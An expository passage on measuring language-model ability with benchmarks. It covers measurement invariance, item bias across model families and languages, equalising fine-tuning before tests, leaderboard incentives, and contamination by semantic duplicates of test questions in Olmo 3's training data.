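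Some comparisons do pass the test of measurement invariance. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues studied 19,474 German secondary school students using measurement-invariant tasks in figural reasoning (reasoning about shapes and patterns). Performance fell by the equivalent of about five IQ points between 2012 and 2022. Because the tasks were invariant, the decline can't be the result of a few outdated tasks. But invariance alone doesn't show that intelligence fell, because students may have become less familiar with all puzzles of this kind.

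### Two verdicts on retesting

Researchers have also tested for measurement invariance in people who retake an ability test, with conflicting results. Reeve and Lam (2005), in *The psychometric paradox of practice effects due to retesting*, reported measurement invariance and stable estimates of ability even though scores had changed. Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, found that retesting introduced bias. Retest scores depended less on g and more on memory, and this change made the test worse at predicting later outcomes.

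The paradox in the 2005 paper's title comes from how the factor model accounts for average scores. If all loadings and intercepts stay the same, a rise in average scores must appear as a rise in some latent ability. Estimates of g can stay the same while scores rise only if the intercepts rise or people improve in a narrower ability, such as spatial reasoning. A claim that practice left a test "invariant" is incomplete unless it specifies which parameters stayed the same and which abilities the model includes.

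The studies' results may also differ because of what people did between sessions. Lievens and colleagues studied tests used for selection, where a rejected candidate has good reason to memorise questions and prepare for the next attempt. A test could be invariant for volunteers who just take it twice but biased for candidates who practise for it. AI developers are more like the candidates, because they know which benchmarks their customers will look at.

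### Four AI benchmarks

This example uses invented numbers to show how the method would work for AI. Suppose a researcher has scores for two generations of models on science, mathematics, reading and coding benchmarks. The loadings are the same in both generations. The later generation is more able by one standard deviation, which adds 9 points in science, 8 in mathematics, 7 in reading and 6 in coding.

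| Benchmark | Rise predicted from ability | Observed rise | Shift in intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Reading | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Coding | 6 | 16 | 10 |

A simple average of the four benchmarks rises by 10 points. The gain in ability accounts for 7.5 of those points, and the coding benchmark's extra 10 points account for the other 2.5.

If the researcher requires equal intercepts, one change in ability has to explain all four rises. The best fit by ordinary least squares is a rise in ability of about 1.26 standard deviations, which predicts score rises of 11.3, 10.1, 8.8 and 7.6 points. These predictions are too high for three benchmarks and far too low for coding, so the scalar step fails. When the researcher lets the coding intercept differ, the estimated rise in ability drops to exactly 1 standard deviation, and the shift in the coding intercept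 accounts for the other 10 points of the coding rise.

The shift shows which benchmark needs explaining, but not what caused the shift. Developers may have trained on the benchmark's questions or on very similar tasks. The benchmark's maintainers may have fixed a fault in the scoring program. Or the new models may be better at programming as a whole than their general ability would predict.

In that last case, whether the extra 10 points count as bias depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Wicherts and Dolan discuss a general-knowledge subtest on which men in Spain and the Netherlands had a higher intercept than women. The difference is bias if the researcher is measuring the broader verbal ability behind several subtests, but it may be genuine if the researcher is measuring general knowledge. Likewise, a software company choosing a coding model may want to count all 16 points,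 but a researcher estimating general ability should count only 6.

The numbers also fit an explanation in which three intercepts differ instead of one. Ability could have risen by 2.67 standard deviations, which fully explains the 16-point gain in coding, while the other three intercepts fell by 15, 13.3 and 11.7 points. Researchers normally prefer the explanation with the fewest intercept shifts. That is sensible if most benchmarks are sound, but AI developers may have trained for most of them. For example, ability could have stayed the same while training added 9 points in science, 8 in mathematics and 7 in reading, but none in coding. The explanation with the fewest shifts would then be that ability rose by one standard deviation and the coding intercept fell by 6 points, so the researcher would discard coding, the only benchmark that training had not inflated.

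### When training raises every score in proportion

If training raises every benchmark score in proportion to the benchmark's loading, the test will find no intercept shifts. Suppose scores on four benchmarks rise by 9, 8, 7 and 6 points, entirely because of training on those benchmarks. If a one-standard-deviation rise in ability would produce exactly the same increases, the data will pass the scalar step.

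The reason is a simple identity. If training adds *k* times the loading to each intercept, the expected score on benchmark *j* becomes:

τⱼ + kλⱼ + λⱼη = τⱼ + λⱼ(η + k)

The left side describes models with the old ability and higher intercepts, and the right side describes models with the old intercepts and ability higher by *k*. Both sides predict the same scores for every model on every benchmark, so collecting more data doesn't help distinguish them.

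Gains from training would rarely match the loadings exactly by accident, but gains of 10, 8, 7 and 5 points are close enough to the predicted pattern to pass the test unless the researcher has very precise averages. A shared question format can also produce the pattern. If all four benchmarks are multiple-choice exams, skill at such exams may be part of what the researcher has labelled "ability", and practice at them will raise every score.

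The solution is to include some benchmarks that the researcher knows developers haven't trained for. In psychometrics, the parts of a test that researchers assume work the same way in both groups are called anchors. Wicherts and Dolan note that if enough parts do work the same way, a researcher can estimate the difference in ability without bias, and then estimate how biased the other parts are.

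Suppose the researcher adds two private benchmarks with loadings of 8 and 6, and scores on them rise by 2 and 1.5 points. Dividing each rise by its loading gives an increase in ability of 0.25 standard deviations. That increase predicts rises of 2.25, 2, 1.75 and 1.5 points on the four public benchmarks. The remaining 6.75, 6, 5.25 and 4.5 points are shifts in the intercepts. Without the private benchmarks, the researcher would have concluded that ability rose four times as much.

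Two anchors are much better than one, because the researcher can check whether they agree. If one implied a rise of 0.25 and the other a rise of 1, at least one would be unsuitable. Anchors also have to measure the same ability as the other benchmarks; a private chess test would be little evidence of whether models had improved at science. Even when the questions are private, developers can train models on similar ones, so the researcher also needs to know how the models were trained.

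### Checking single questions

The same reasoning applies to individual questions within a benchmark. A question shows differential item functioning when groups matched on overall ability succeed on it at different rates. In item response theory, a question that is harder for one group at equal ability has a higher difficulty, *b*, in that group, which corresponds to a shifted intercept. A question that separates strong from weak test-takers more sharply in one group has a higher discrimination, *a*, in that group, which corresponds to a different loading.

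Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) give a simple argument in *Position* for expecting such differences between language models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law but only 303 on chemistry, or about 13% and 2% of its 14,042 questions. If a developer trains a model on legal material and its accuracy on the law questions rises by 20 points, its average on the whole exam rises by 2.5 points. The same improvement in chemistry adds only 0.4. The researchers think it absurd to say that legal training raised the model's general intelligence, and conclude that nobody can claim MMLU is invariant between models fine-tuned to different degrees on different data.

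The argument is sound as a warning, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. The exam may still be useful for measuring a common ability, since a researcher who knows about the legal training can let the law questions differ and compare the models on the others. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models under suitable conditions, but they object to treating the score as a measurement of a trait.

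Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, supply some numbers. They analysed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to all the MMLU questions, and compared families of models using the Mantel-Haenszel method, a standard check for differential item functioning. They sorted the models into ten bands of ability, so that they compared models only with others of similar ability. Within a band, the method counts how many models in each family got a question right. It then combines the bands into one odds ratio:

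odds ratio = Σ(aₖdₖ / nₖ) / Σ(bₖcₖ / nₖ)

In band *k*, *a* models in the reference family answered correctly and *b* answered wrongly. In the other family, *c* answered correctly and *d* wrongly, and *n* is the total number of models in both families. In an invented example with one band, 20 of 40 reference models and 15 of 20 models in the other family answer correctly. The odds ratio is (20 × 5) / (20 × 15), or one third. At about equal ability, the reference models have a third of the other family's odds of answering correctly, so the question favours the other family.

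The reference family was Llama, Meta's open-weight models, represented by 319 models. Moderate or large differences appeared on 42.9% of the questions for the Mixtral family, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. In all three comparisons, these questions were 7 to 8 percentage points more common in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. That excess remained in a second analysis based on 4,714 questions that had shown only negligible differences between families.

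These differences are widespread, so two models with the same MMLU score often have different strengths. The differences don't show that anyone trained on the test, because model families also vary in pretraining text, design and post-training, any of which could make some questions easier for one family. Comparing single questions also has the same blind spot, because it matches models on overall performance. If a developer had trained one family equally well on every MMLU question, its models would land in higher ability bands, next to Llama models that were more capable, and no single question would stand out.

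Paquin and Jain also compared generations of models, which is closer to the Flynn effect. They estimated the difficulty of each question separately for 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, and for 606 more recent ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.83, whereas measurement error alone would have given a correlation of about 0.97. Questions that were hard for the early models mostly stayed hard, but their relative difficulty changed more than chance would explain. This comparison would also miss any gain from training that made all questions easier by the same amount.

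### The same models in different languages

A difference between two families could come from the questions or from how the researchers matched the models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, avoided part of this problem by giving the same models translated versions of the same tests. They tested 102 models on 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from a multilingual MMLU in seven languages.

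The models do worse overall in some languages, so the researchers first put the question difficulties on a common scale. For each language, they anchored the scale on the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages. They then checked whether each remaining question was harder or easier than in English after this adjustment. On average, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions shifted significantly in difficulty. The highest rates were 69% on MMLU, for Swahili, and 63% on the mathematics problems, for Swahili and Telugu. Among the questions that shifted, the chance of a correct answer changed by roughly 38 percentage points on average, measured at each question's own level of difficulty.

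Nobody trained the models between the two versions of a test, yet large shifts were common. A shifted question by itself is therefore weak evidence of task-specific training. Either a poor translation or memorization of the English original could produce a shift. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to read the translations and know what was in the training data.

Dhar and colleagues chose as anchors the questions that looked most stable in the same results they were testing. This is a reasonable way to find questions that behave differently from the rest, but it can't reveal a change that affected all questions equally, because the anchors would have changed too. To measure the effect of training, a researcher would have to choose anchors using outside knowledge of which questions the developer had not trained for.

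### Few models, and many close relatives

Invariance tests need many reasonably independent test-takers, and language models don't meet either requirement well. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built on very few pretrained ones. They also note that researchers haven't agreed on what a representative sample of models would be. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models include 869 distinct ones, which cover 50 combinations of base family and size.

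Close relatives tend to get the same questions right. If 1,000 models consist of 50 groups of 20, and the correlation between two models in the same group is 0.8, the effective sample size is:

1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.8) ≈ 62

Paquin and Jain conclude that redundancy inflates the statistical significance of their results but not the size of the effects. That is plausible for their analyses of the whole set of models. Redundancy is more likely to distort comparisons between families, because a family may consist mostly of fine-tuned copies of one or two base models. A quirk of one base model then appears in dozens of models and looks like a property of the family.

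Samples of the most advanced models are far smaller. Dhar and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and Paquin and Jain tested only open-weight ones. An evaluator comparing successive generations of leading commercial models might have only ten models per generation, from a handful of companies. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.5 between two benchmarks is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.2 to 0.86, so the evaluator can barely estimate the loadings, let alone check that they are equal across generations.

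In such a small sample, passing the test is weak evidence of invariance. In the four-benchmark example, the coding intercept rose by 10 points. Suppose coding scores scatter around their expected values with a standard deviation of 12 points. With 100 independent models in each generation, the standard error of the shift is about 1.7 points if the evaluator knows the change in ability exactly, so the shift is unmistakable. With ten in each, the standard error is about 5.4 points even under that assumption, and the shift isn't statistically significant. For a single new model, a coding score 10 points above its expected value would be unremarkable.

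AI researchers can change the test-takers, which psychologists studying past generations couldn't do. As Sühr and colleagues suggest, they can control what a model knows by fixing its training data or by training it further on the task in a test. They could train copies of one model differently and see which benchmark scores rise more than their loadings predict. Because the copies come from the same model, differences in pretraining or design couldn't explain the result.

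## Giving every language model the same practice before the test

An evaluator comparing two language models rarely knows how much practice each has had at the kind of task being tested. One remedy is to give both models so much extra practice that the earlier difference hardly matters. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025) and tried it on 56 models. They compare it to altitude training, which left some runners better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and it became a normal way to prepare.

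Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. Unlike contamination, it doesn't require the model to see any of the benchmark's questions. For example, the developers of Qwen 1.5 mixed instructions paired with good responses into the pretraining text. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data partly by checking which mixtures led to good benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo's team regards these practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and tries to correct for them.

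### Older and newer models with equal compute

All 56 were base models, which developers have pretrained but not yet taught to chat or follow instructions. They ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Thirty-four dated from before November 2023, two from that month and 20 from later months, up to June 2024. The researchers split the models at November 2023 because in late 2023 developers' technical reports began to mention practices like those above. Moving the split to September 2023 or January 2024 made little difference.

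A fair comparison has to allow for compute, the amount of calculation that went into pretraining. The researchers estimated it as:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³. By this estimate, the two models used similar amounts of training compute, although Llama 2 70B is almost nine times as large.

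The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Models only guess until the log of their compute reaches cₑ, and above that point accuracy rises at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. θ is therefore the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark.

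### What remained after equal practice

Next, the researchers fine-tuned every model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 examples of mathematical reasoning. Each model went through the examples three times. The gap between newer and older models shrank to half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and some that had scored no better than guessing now scored well above that level.

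The method depends on practice having diminishing returns. Suppose that T units of practice add 20 × (1 − e⁻ᵀ) points to a score. An older model has had no practice, and an equally able newer one has had 2 units, so the newer model leads by 17.3 points. If both get 3 more units, the lead falls to 0.9 points, because both have gained nearly the maximum of 20 points from practice. But if both get only half a unit more, the newer model still leads by 10.5 points, and an evaluator could mistake that for greater ability.

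The researchers also tested their method on a gap they created by fine-tuning copies of older models and leaving other copies unchanged. The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. After both groups received further practice, the lead was 0.6 points. This is the paper's best evidence that equal practice can cancel an advantage from earlier practice, because both groups started as the same models.

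It is less certain that newer models had no other advantage. A second regression estimated the remaining advantage on GSM8K at 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so the data are compatible with a true advantage of about six points, nearly a third of the original gap. For MMLU the estimate was −0.4 with a standard error of 0.9, so the data are compatible with only a much smaller advantage.

The results on other benchmarks were mixed, though the researchers reused the same practice material instead of choosing new examples for each one.

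| Benchmark | Gap before practice, in points | Gap after practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

After practice, only the gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH were still statistically significant. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the MMLU Pro questions to four options, the gap after practice fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant, so at least some of the remaining gap probably came from the mismatch between the practice and the test.

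Equal practice also changed the models' rankings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the average model moved 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, where one model moved 21. With equal practice, the best accuracy for a given amount of compute improved only a fifth or a sixth as much after November 2023. This measure leaves out a practical advantage of newer models. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B and is much cheaper to run because it is smaller.

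### Multiple choice and mathematics

For MMLU, there is good evidence that most of the newer models' advantage was skill at the multiple-choice format. The newer models' lead fell to less than one point under cloze evaluation, in which evaluators present a question without lettered options and check which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. The researchers also tried the reverse on two benchmarks that normally use cloze evaluation, where newer models had no significant lead. When these were rewritten as multiple-choice tests, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school questions, and by 11.4 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Memorised questions can't easily explain this, because the questions were the same in both versions.

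GSM8K had no such check, and the practice was much heavier, about 200 million tokens of mathematics. That is enough to teach a model some mathematics as well as the format. If the older models caught up by learning to reason through word problems, then the newer models' lead had been a real skill that took little training to acquire. Equal practice can show that a little extra training closes a gap, but not whether the skill behind the gap carries over to other tasks.

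### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models show no sign of it and larger ones improve sharply. Without practice, the older models scored no better than chance on MMLU until they reached about 1.3 × 10²² operations of compute. Practice on 64,000 examples lowered that threshold about 23-fold, to 5.6 × 10²⁰. On GSM8K, practice on 320,000 examples lowered the threshold about 17-fold. Accuracy also rose more steadily with compute. A straight line on the log scale accounted for 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before practice and 95% after it.

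A likely explanation is that smaller models knew some of the answers but couldn't reliably pick the matching letter. Scores on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag fit this explanation, since they rose smoothly under cloze evaluation but jumped when the questions became multiple choice. Other researchers had blamed such jumps on all-or-nothing scoring and suggested using the Brier score instead, which accounts for the probabilities a model assigns to the answers. But the jump on MMLU remained under the Brier score, so the choice of metric can't be the whole explanation.

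After practice, smaller models scored above guessing level, but the very smallest still did not. The finding also covers only a few benchmarks of short questions, so it is weak evidence about abilities such as completing a long programming project. It does show that a model scoring at guessing level can have knowledge that a modest amount of fine-tuning would reveal.

### Sixty-one models on 24 benchmarks

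These results cover models from 2024 and earlier. In a follow-up paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) asked whether equal practice makes model rankings agree across benchmarks. They tested 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters each, on 24 benchmarks that ranged from grammar to medicine. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 models.

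Their measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, which compares how two benchmarks order every possible pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The average τ rose from 0.52 without practice to 0.76 with it, and agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Sixty-one models form 1,830 pairs. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks order about 440 of those model pairs differently, and a τ of 0.76 means about 220.

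Much of this agreement comes from differences in model size. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and after practice the large ones ranked above the small ones on almost every benchmark. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still disagreed about the order of more than a third of the pairs. Among models with 9 to 10 billion, it rose more, from 0.15 to 0.43. Equal practice would therefore help someone choosing between models of similar size less than the headline figure suggests. The researchers also excluded five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models didn't improve with fine-tuning, which is reasonable for a study of practice but limits the results to benchmarks where practice works.

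Zhang and colleagues have evidence that the new rankings reflect more than how well each model responds to fine-tuning. They measured how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia and two other websites, using only pages from 2025, after all the models had come out. For base models, the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. Equal practice seems to bring out differences that were already there. For models that developers had trained to follow instructions, the figure was only 0.51.

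### Practice without a training set

The choice of practice material can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the training dataset.

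Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a reward. The model first practises on the single example, then on the test questions without their answers, where it earns a reward whenever its answer matches the most common one among its 32 attempts. Practising on the test questions could inflate scores on those questions, so the researchers let some models practise on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The models did almost equally well on both halves.

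Wang and Heckel used this method to re-examine models that other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reason. In the published results, these models beat the original by 27 points on average, but the lead almost disappeared once all the models had the same practice. Wang and Heckel conclude that many such gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. One exception was a model trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, which kept its advantage.

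The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The practice was reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which is also how other researchers had produced many of the gains. If such training improves reasoning, it would have improved the original model's reasoning too, and the gap would still have closed. The tests also capped answers at about 3,000 tokens, which may have held back models that had learned to reason at length. The results do show that the gains are easy to reproduce, and that training on a stronger model's solutions can add something that this kind of practice doesn't.

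### Access, cost and saturation

All three studies used models whose weights (parameter values) anyone can download. Many leading commercial models are available only through a company's servers, and Zhang and colleagues note that some providers don't easily allow fine-tuning. In those cases, an outside evaluator needs the developer's help. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt works with any model, but it is a weaker substitute for fine-tuning. With five examples, the average τ in Zhang and colleagues' study was 0.61, about a third of the way from its value with no practice to its value after fine-tuning.

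Giving every model the same practice also takes a lot of compute. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, compared with about 400 hours for all the testing. In a trial on GSM8K with one small model, Wang and Heckel found that ordinary fine-tuning took 32 times as much compute as running the test, and their own method took 6.6 times as much. But their method relies on majority votes among answers, so it doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where two correct programs can look different.

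A model that has already had a lot of practice gains little from more, and can even get worse. At the usual training settings, the Qwen 2 models and four others lost accuracy, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to train them more gently. This is harmless if the evaluator can give every other model enough practice to reach the same point. That was possible with the models of 2024, but an evaluator may not be able to match a company that has practised for a benchmark on a huge scale with proprietary data. A gap like the 10.5 points in the earlier example would then remain. So a gap that closes is informative, but one that remains could mean either that the leading model is more capable or that the others had too little practice.

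Equal practice could also weaken the incentive to train for the test. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) treat a benchmark as a game in which developers can spend resources to inflate their scores. They proved that under current benchmarks this game has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could do better by changing its own plan alone. Suppose two companies have models that would score 70 and 68 without special training. The second trains for the test and reaches 71, the first responds with 72, and this continues until one company decides the lead isn't worth the extra training. Once it gives up, the other can cut back too, and the cycle can start again. If the organiser gives every model the same practice before ranking them, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. In reality,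 the benefit would depend on the organiser's practice being thorough enough that companies would gain almost nothing by adding their own.

### Potential and performance as released

Giving every model the same practice measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, which can differ a lot from its performance as released. Wang and Heckel tested MedGemma, a small medical model, on diagnosing patients from hospital records. Its accuracy was 69.4% as released and 86% after practice. A hospital that plans to use the model unchanged should go by the first figure, but one with the staff and data to fine-tune it should care more about the second.

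Potential is also the better guide for a developer choosing between partly trained versions of a model, because the chosen version will get much more training anyway. The same is true for a researcher testing whether a new pretraining method makes better use of compute. In safety testing, whether potential is the better guide depends partly on whether a dangerous user could fine-tune the model.

Which model has more potential depends on the amount and kind of practice. A model that learns quickly may lead after 1,000 examples and fall behind after 100,000, so a score after practice means little unless the evaluator also describes that practice. A company choosing a model to adapt should test each candidate after about as much practice as it will be able to give the chosen model later.

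Neither a model's score as released nor its score after fine-tuning is enough to show how well it handles tasks unlike any it has trained on. The released model may have had practice that the evaluator doesn't know about, and fine-tuning on a new kind of task makes that kind of task familiar.

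## Training on near copies of test questions

Evaluators often keep some of a benchmark's questions out of training to check whether a model has learned more than the answers. If it does as well on these held-out questions as on the others, memorised answers can't explain its score. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) investigated what else could explain it by training a model on rewritten versions of half the questions in one benchmark. The model's score rose just as much on the other half, but not on a related benchmark.

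### Semantic duplicates

MBPP is a benchmark of short Python exercises that a beginner could solve. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list, for example by turning (1, (2, 3), 4) into (1, 2, 3, 4). MBPP's solution works from the end of the list, keeps a stack of unfinished inner lists, and reverses the result at the end. Researchers found a different solution in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It works from the front and calls itself on each inner list it reaches. The two programs share few phrases, but a model that learned to write the second could answer the test question.

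Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. An exact duplicate contains the question word for word. Soft contamination is contamination by semantic duplicates, and it doesn't require a leak. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), an earlier version of their paper, notes that people can independently write similar examples.

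Developers mostly filter their training data by matching strings of text. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for 13 consecutive words shared with a test question, and for GPT-4 it looked for 50 shared characters. Neither method would catch the list-flattening example. Spiesberger and colleagues tried seven filters on the semantic duplicates they had found, and none removed more than 6.5% on its own. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the duplicates of CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.6% of those of MBPP. The test somewhat understates how well the filters work, because Olmo's developers had already filtered the data and had probably removed the copies that are easy to catch, but it does show that many duplicates get through.

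### The search through Olmo 3's training data

Most developers keep their training data secret, but anyone can download Olmo 3's. The researchers took a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They used a separate language model to turn each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. They did the same with the test questions and compared the lists by cosine similarity:

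similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, out of a maximum of 1.

Even among pairs of passages with similarity above 0.8, only about 60% to 85% were duplicates. For each MBPP and CodeForces question, the researchers therefore had one of Google's Gemini models judge the 100 closest passages from each of five training datasets. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the pairs the first had accepted as duplicates.

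Every MBPP question had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of CodeForces problems. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles, Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in the reinforcement learning data. Among puzzles with grids of four by four or larger, the share was 70% or more. Olmo's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and the researchers think the copies are the likely reason. But the score had risen more in the previous stage, from 18% to 28.4%, and they found no copies in that stage's data. Olmo's developers have since fixed the error.

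The 100% figure for MBPP partly reflects how elementary the questions are. One asks for the volume of a sphere, and its "duplicate" is a line of code in another language containing the formula, which any broad collection of text will include. In CodeForces, 63% of the duplicate pairs used the same algorithm to solve problems with different descriptions. Much of the skill in competitive programming is recognising that a new problem calls for a familiar algorithm, so many of these pairs look more like ordinary study material than leaked answers.

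The researchers call their figures lower bounds because they searched only a sample of the pretraining data and their judge missed some real duplicates. But false positives could inflate the share of questions with at least one duplicate. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of passages, a question with no real duplicates among 100 candidates would have a 63% chance of appearing to have one. This hardly matters for MBPP, since the judge accepted about 40% of a random sample from the closest 0.1% of passages. Duplicates of CodeForces problems are much rarer, so the CodeForces figure is less reliable.

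### Training on half of each benchmark

To measure the effect of such duplicates, the researchers split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of the questions in one half. They trained Olmo to imitate step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. They then tested Olmo on the original questions from both halves, and on a related benchmark as a control.

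The third benchmark, besides MBPP and ZebraLogic, was 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, each with two suspects. The search had found nothing like these stories in Olmo's training data. MuSR's creators generated each story from an outline of facts, and the researchers made semantic duplicates by writing a new story from the same outline, sometimes after changing facts that didn't affect who was guilty. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the questions and produced different Python solutions.

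The table gives accuracy in percent. "Similar texts" are passages from Olmo's training data that were close to the test questions by cosine similarity but weren't duplicates.

| Benchmark and control | Training material | Trained half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR; TrueDetective | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | New story, same outline | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
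| | New story, several facts changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| | Similar texts | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic; ARC Challenge | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Reworded, shuffled and new categories | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | Similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP; HumanEval | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
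| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Olmo's accuracy on MuSR rose by about 20 points on both halves of the benchmark, whether it had trained on the original stories or on new ones. It can't have memorised the answers to mysteries it had never seen, so it probably learned how to solve this kind of mystery, for example by checking each suspect's means, motive and opportunity. But its score on TrueDetective, another test built on detective stories, barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for this pattern, in which training on duplicates of some questions raises scores on the benchmark's other questions but not on related benchmarks.

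The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret. Exact duplicates helped on both halves, but Olmo had already trained on copies of about half the puzzles, so many puzzles in the "other half" weren't new to it. Semantic duplicates hardly helped, and combining all three kinds of change made Olmo worse. The researchers suggest that the altered puzzles, and the solutions written for them, were too different from the test.

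MBPP doesn't fit the pattern. Training on exact duplicates raised scores by 16.6 points on the trained half and 2.4 on the other, which is close to plain memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised the two halves by 8.7 and 7.2 points, and raised HumanEval, another test of writing short Python functions, by 11.7. These figures are imprecise because each test has only a few hundred questions, and the HumanEval gain is only about twice its standard error. The earlier version of the paper suggests that the varied solutions forced the model to generalise. If so, training on near copies of a test can build a skill that carries over to other tests, at least very similar ones.

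### A small share of near copies

Few developers would train a model on nothing but near copies of a test, so the researchers also tried a lower dose. About 40% of the sampled passages from the closest 0.1% were duplicates of a given MBPP question, and 0.4 × 0.001 is 4 in 10,000. They applied this rate to MuSR. Starting with 10,000 ordinary training examples, they replaced 500 with duplicates of the 125 stories in one half, four for each story. They trained three base models on this mixture, on a mixture with exact duplicates, and on the ordinary examples alone. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other half was:

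| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary data | With exact duplicates | With semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 65.6 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 75.0 | 74.7 |

Semantic duplicates added 10 or 11 points compared with ordinary data in all three models, so the effect isn't limited to Olmo. But the gain can take many repetitions to appear. After five passes, Olmo had gained nothing from the semantic duplicates, while Qwen3 had gained 5 points and Qwen3.5 nearly 13.

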